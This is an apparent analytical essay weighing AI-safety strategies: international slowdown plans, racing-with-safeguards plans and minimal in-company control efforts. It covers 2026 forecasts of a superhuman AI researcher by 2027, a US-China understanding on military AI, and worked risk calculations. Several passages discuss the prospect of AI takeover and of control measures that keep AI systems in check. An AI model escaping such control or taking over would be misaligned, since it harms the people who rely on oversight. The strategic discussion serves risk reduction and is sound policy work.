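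The most specific result in Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Unlike Plan A, which limits what companies build, the understanding concerns how armies use AI, so a company could train an AI able to take over without violating it.

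Neither government has announced any of the measures Plan A starts with, such as a joint register of AI chips, foreign inspectors in data centres or a stop to new training runs. They also haven't agreed to publish research or set a shared ceiling on capabilities. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A would look more like the American and Soviet war effort in the 1940s than one big treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The current dialogue could be a beginning, since a few meetings and a proposed hotline are the same kind of contact on a much smaller scale.

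American policy on chips looks more like a mild form of Plan B. Three days before Trump's speech, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under Plan B, the project would use its extra time for safety, but nothing in Bessent's remarks suggests that American companies will slow down if China does.

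In July, thezvi judged that the world was mostly still on Plan D, and that still seems right. AI 2040 does not expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. There is some political will, however. Lawmakers and industry leaders urged Trump to seek a safety framework before the September summit, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee six days after it. People who want a slowdown can now present their case in Washington, but they don't make the decisions.

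### The decision may come before 2029

In AI 2040, the 2028 presidential election centers on AI, and the winner chooses a plan in 2029. By then, according to Astral Codex Ten, several alarming new models have convinced the government that it has lost control of the situation. The scenario's authors wanted something like Plan A sooner, because they were unsure how much time was left.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" much sooner than they did in August. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 forecasts that one will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development a lot. They define the term as roughly the point where a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human research team and no AIs. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually everything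 will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. After they fitted the model to the new figure, its median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. This rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. The model's earlier forecast was also badly off, so its new one may be wrong too.

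thezvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, and also bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback for a slower world. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2022 had doubted that plans mattered so much, now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

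An earlier date hurts Plan A most. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office. A candidate who campaigned in 2028 for a slowdown would take power more than a year after the forecast date, so Trump would have to choose the plan. The first round of declarations and inspections takes a year in the story, and some of the checking equipment still needs a year or two of development. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement. Companies can stop training before the devices that verify the pause are finished, although their rivals would have to take more on trust.

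Plans B and C both depend on a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it. China might even steal the model. Chip restrictions would still limit how many copies China could run, but a company counting on a six-month lead might have almost none. Under either plan, security therefore has to come before the pause.

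Plan C also leaves less time to prepare. At the time of the November forecast, the end of 2028 was almost 26 months away, while the middle of 2027 was less than eight months away. A company would have less than a third of the time to build its safeguards, test them and decide when to stop.

Plan D changes least, since its ten employees never had extra months to plan with. But they can use only methods that are ready. Even an excellent control method may arrive too late for the AIs it was meant for if it needs two more years of research. A company with almost no safety effort has nobody to carry out even Plan D, so any help would have to come from governments, other companies or whistleblowers.

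Supporters of Plan S also have little time. MIRI's treaty would stop development before anyone could automate AI research, which under the new forecast leaves only months to negotiate it. A halt needs less new research than the other plans, which helps when time is short, but it requires the most political will.

### Prepare for the likely case or push for a better one?

Shlegeris argued in January 2025 that more people should plan for pessimistic cases like that of the ten employees. He thought such cases were especially likely if powerful AI came soon. If he was right about that, the new forecasts strengthen his argument.

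One commenter on *Ten people on the inside*, who had for several years predicted AGI between 2026 and 2028, complained that people kept planning for the 2030s. The commenter thought they neglected the near term because it was hard to think of plans for it. Another reader warned against overcorrecting, since plans differ enormously in how much they would help, and the best use of someone's time may be a plan that would work only in a minority of futures.

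AI 2040 takes roughly this second view. Its introduction guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and carry on because they see themselves as the lesser evil. It agrees that people should generally choose the lesser evil, but declines to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship. It instead advocates something good, which it considers possible if enough people do the same.

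Greenblatt gives a more practical reason to push for Plan A. He thinks it is unlikely to happen, but that it still works fairly well if governments carry it out only partly or badly. He expects compliance checks and very strong transparency to help a lot by themselves, and thinks weak versions can grow into better ones (his comments are in thezvi's collection of reactions). Some of Kokotajlo's smaller policy proposals would fit this description, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that would otherwise use 60% for research would have to cut that share by two thirds.

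Many readers doubted that governments would go even that far. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale and joked that brave leadership was scarcer than AI chips. Other critics thought the United States would only accept a deal that left China behind, which China would refuse. thezvi accepts that there may be no terms both would sign, but points out that many past agreements also looked impossible until something changed. He gives Covid as an example. In January 2020, almost nobody would have predicted months of lockdowns and trillions of dollars in payments. More planning then would have been very valuable, even though most people would have dismissed it.

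Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed preparing for such a change by having people who disagree about AI name in advance the events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown or pause. Both sides could accept, since sceptics expect that these events won't happen and worried people expect that they will. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone could get people to keep to the agreement, because developers have repeatedly rushed ahead after events that people once considered obvious warnings.

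### What a better chance of Plan A is worth

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance of Plan A. Then

total risk = p × risk under Plan A + (1 − p) × risk otherwise

Suppose the risk is 15% under Plan A, which is Kokotajlo's figure, and 50% otherwise. The 50% is only an illustration. Raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 20% changes the total from

0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 50% = 48.25% to 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 50% = 43%

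If the chance of Plan A stayed at 5%, safety work could achieve the same reduction in overall risk by cutting the risk in all other cases by about 5.5 points, from 50% to 44.5%. By comparison, Lifland estimates a total difference of 15 points between Plans D and C.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing from the first.

| Assumption | Fall in total risk from pushing for Plan A | Cut in the other cases that does as much |
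|---|---|---|
| Chance of Plan A rises from 5% to 20% | 5.25 points | 5.5 points |
| It rises only to 8% | 1.05 points | 1.1 points |
| Risk otherwise is 90%, as Kokotajlo thinks of a race | 11.25 points | 11.8 points |
| Risk otherwise is 45%, as Greenblatt thinks of a race | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |
| It stays at 5%, but there is a 20% chance of a partial version with 35% risk | 3 points | 3.2 points |

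The second row is probably the most important. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A at 5–20%, and a campaign that raised the true chance from 5% to 20% would be extraordinarily successful. If the campaign has only until 2027, a rise of three percentage points may already be optimistic. The last row supports Greenblatt, because pushing for Plan A can be worthwhile even if it never makes the full plan more likely.

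The difficulty with the safety work is getting the companies that matter to use it. If only half of the other cases involved a company willing to use a new safeguard, the safeguard would have to cut the risk in those cases by 11 points to match the first row.

The calculation also leaves out the resources each result would require and who could bring it about. A control expert may be no use in a negotiation and a diplomat can't test an AI's safeguards, but some people, such as engineers who understand hardware, do have a choice. They could help secure a company's computers or work on devices that would let China and the United States check each other's data centres. Kokotajlo wants more of them to work on the devices.

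### Do fallback plans weaken the demand for better ones?

A company that can point to a plan for racing fairly safely can more easily refuse to slow down. Politicians may also find it convenient to hear that ten good engineers can lower the risk. People who develop Plans C and D could therefore make Plan A less likely, even if they would all prefer Plan A.

On the same illustrative figures, if work on fallback plans lowers the chance of Plan A from 5% to 3%, it still reduces the total risk as long as it cuts the risk in the other cases by more than about 0.7 points, which is a small cut. But if the work lowered the chance of Plan A from 20% to 5%, it would have to cut the risk in the other cases by 5.5 points to compensate. The worry therefore matters more as a slowdown becomes a serious possibility. There is currently little demand for a slowdown that fallback plans could weaken, though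 a company might use them to delay a law that was about to pass.

Work under a weak plan can also increase political will, which is why Shlegeris wants his ten employees to gather evidence. Suppose their safeguards cut the risk by two percentage points in the cases without Plan A, and their evidence raises the chance of Plan A from 5% to 8%. The total risk then falls by 2.9 points, compared with 1.9 from the safeguards alone.

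Evidence from a racing company has now changed some minds. Within days, a METR report that used Anthropic's internal data had shifted the forecasts of people who study the subject full-time and helped turn them towards an immediate pause. It hasn't yet had a visible effect on the president, who rejected regulation two weeks after the report was published. Evidence may need longer to influence a government, or it may need to be something voters can see. People who work on fallback plans can help by publishing what they find and by saying how much risk would remain, as Shlegeris did with his own plan.

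Larsen would like the alternatives worked out as thoroughly as Plan A. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), he wrote that nobody had publicly done this for any of the competing proposals, and that problems can stay hidden until someone tries to write down how events would go. The most useful addition might be a version of Plan A that begins in 2027, with the present leaders and only the verification equipment that already exists. Until someone writes one, the safest investments are those that several plans could use. Good security would protect a company's lead under Plan C and would also keep the most dangerous models from leaking under a treaty. Control tools that ten people can install would also work for a government with six extra years.
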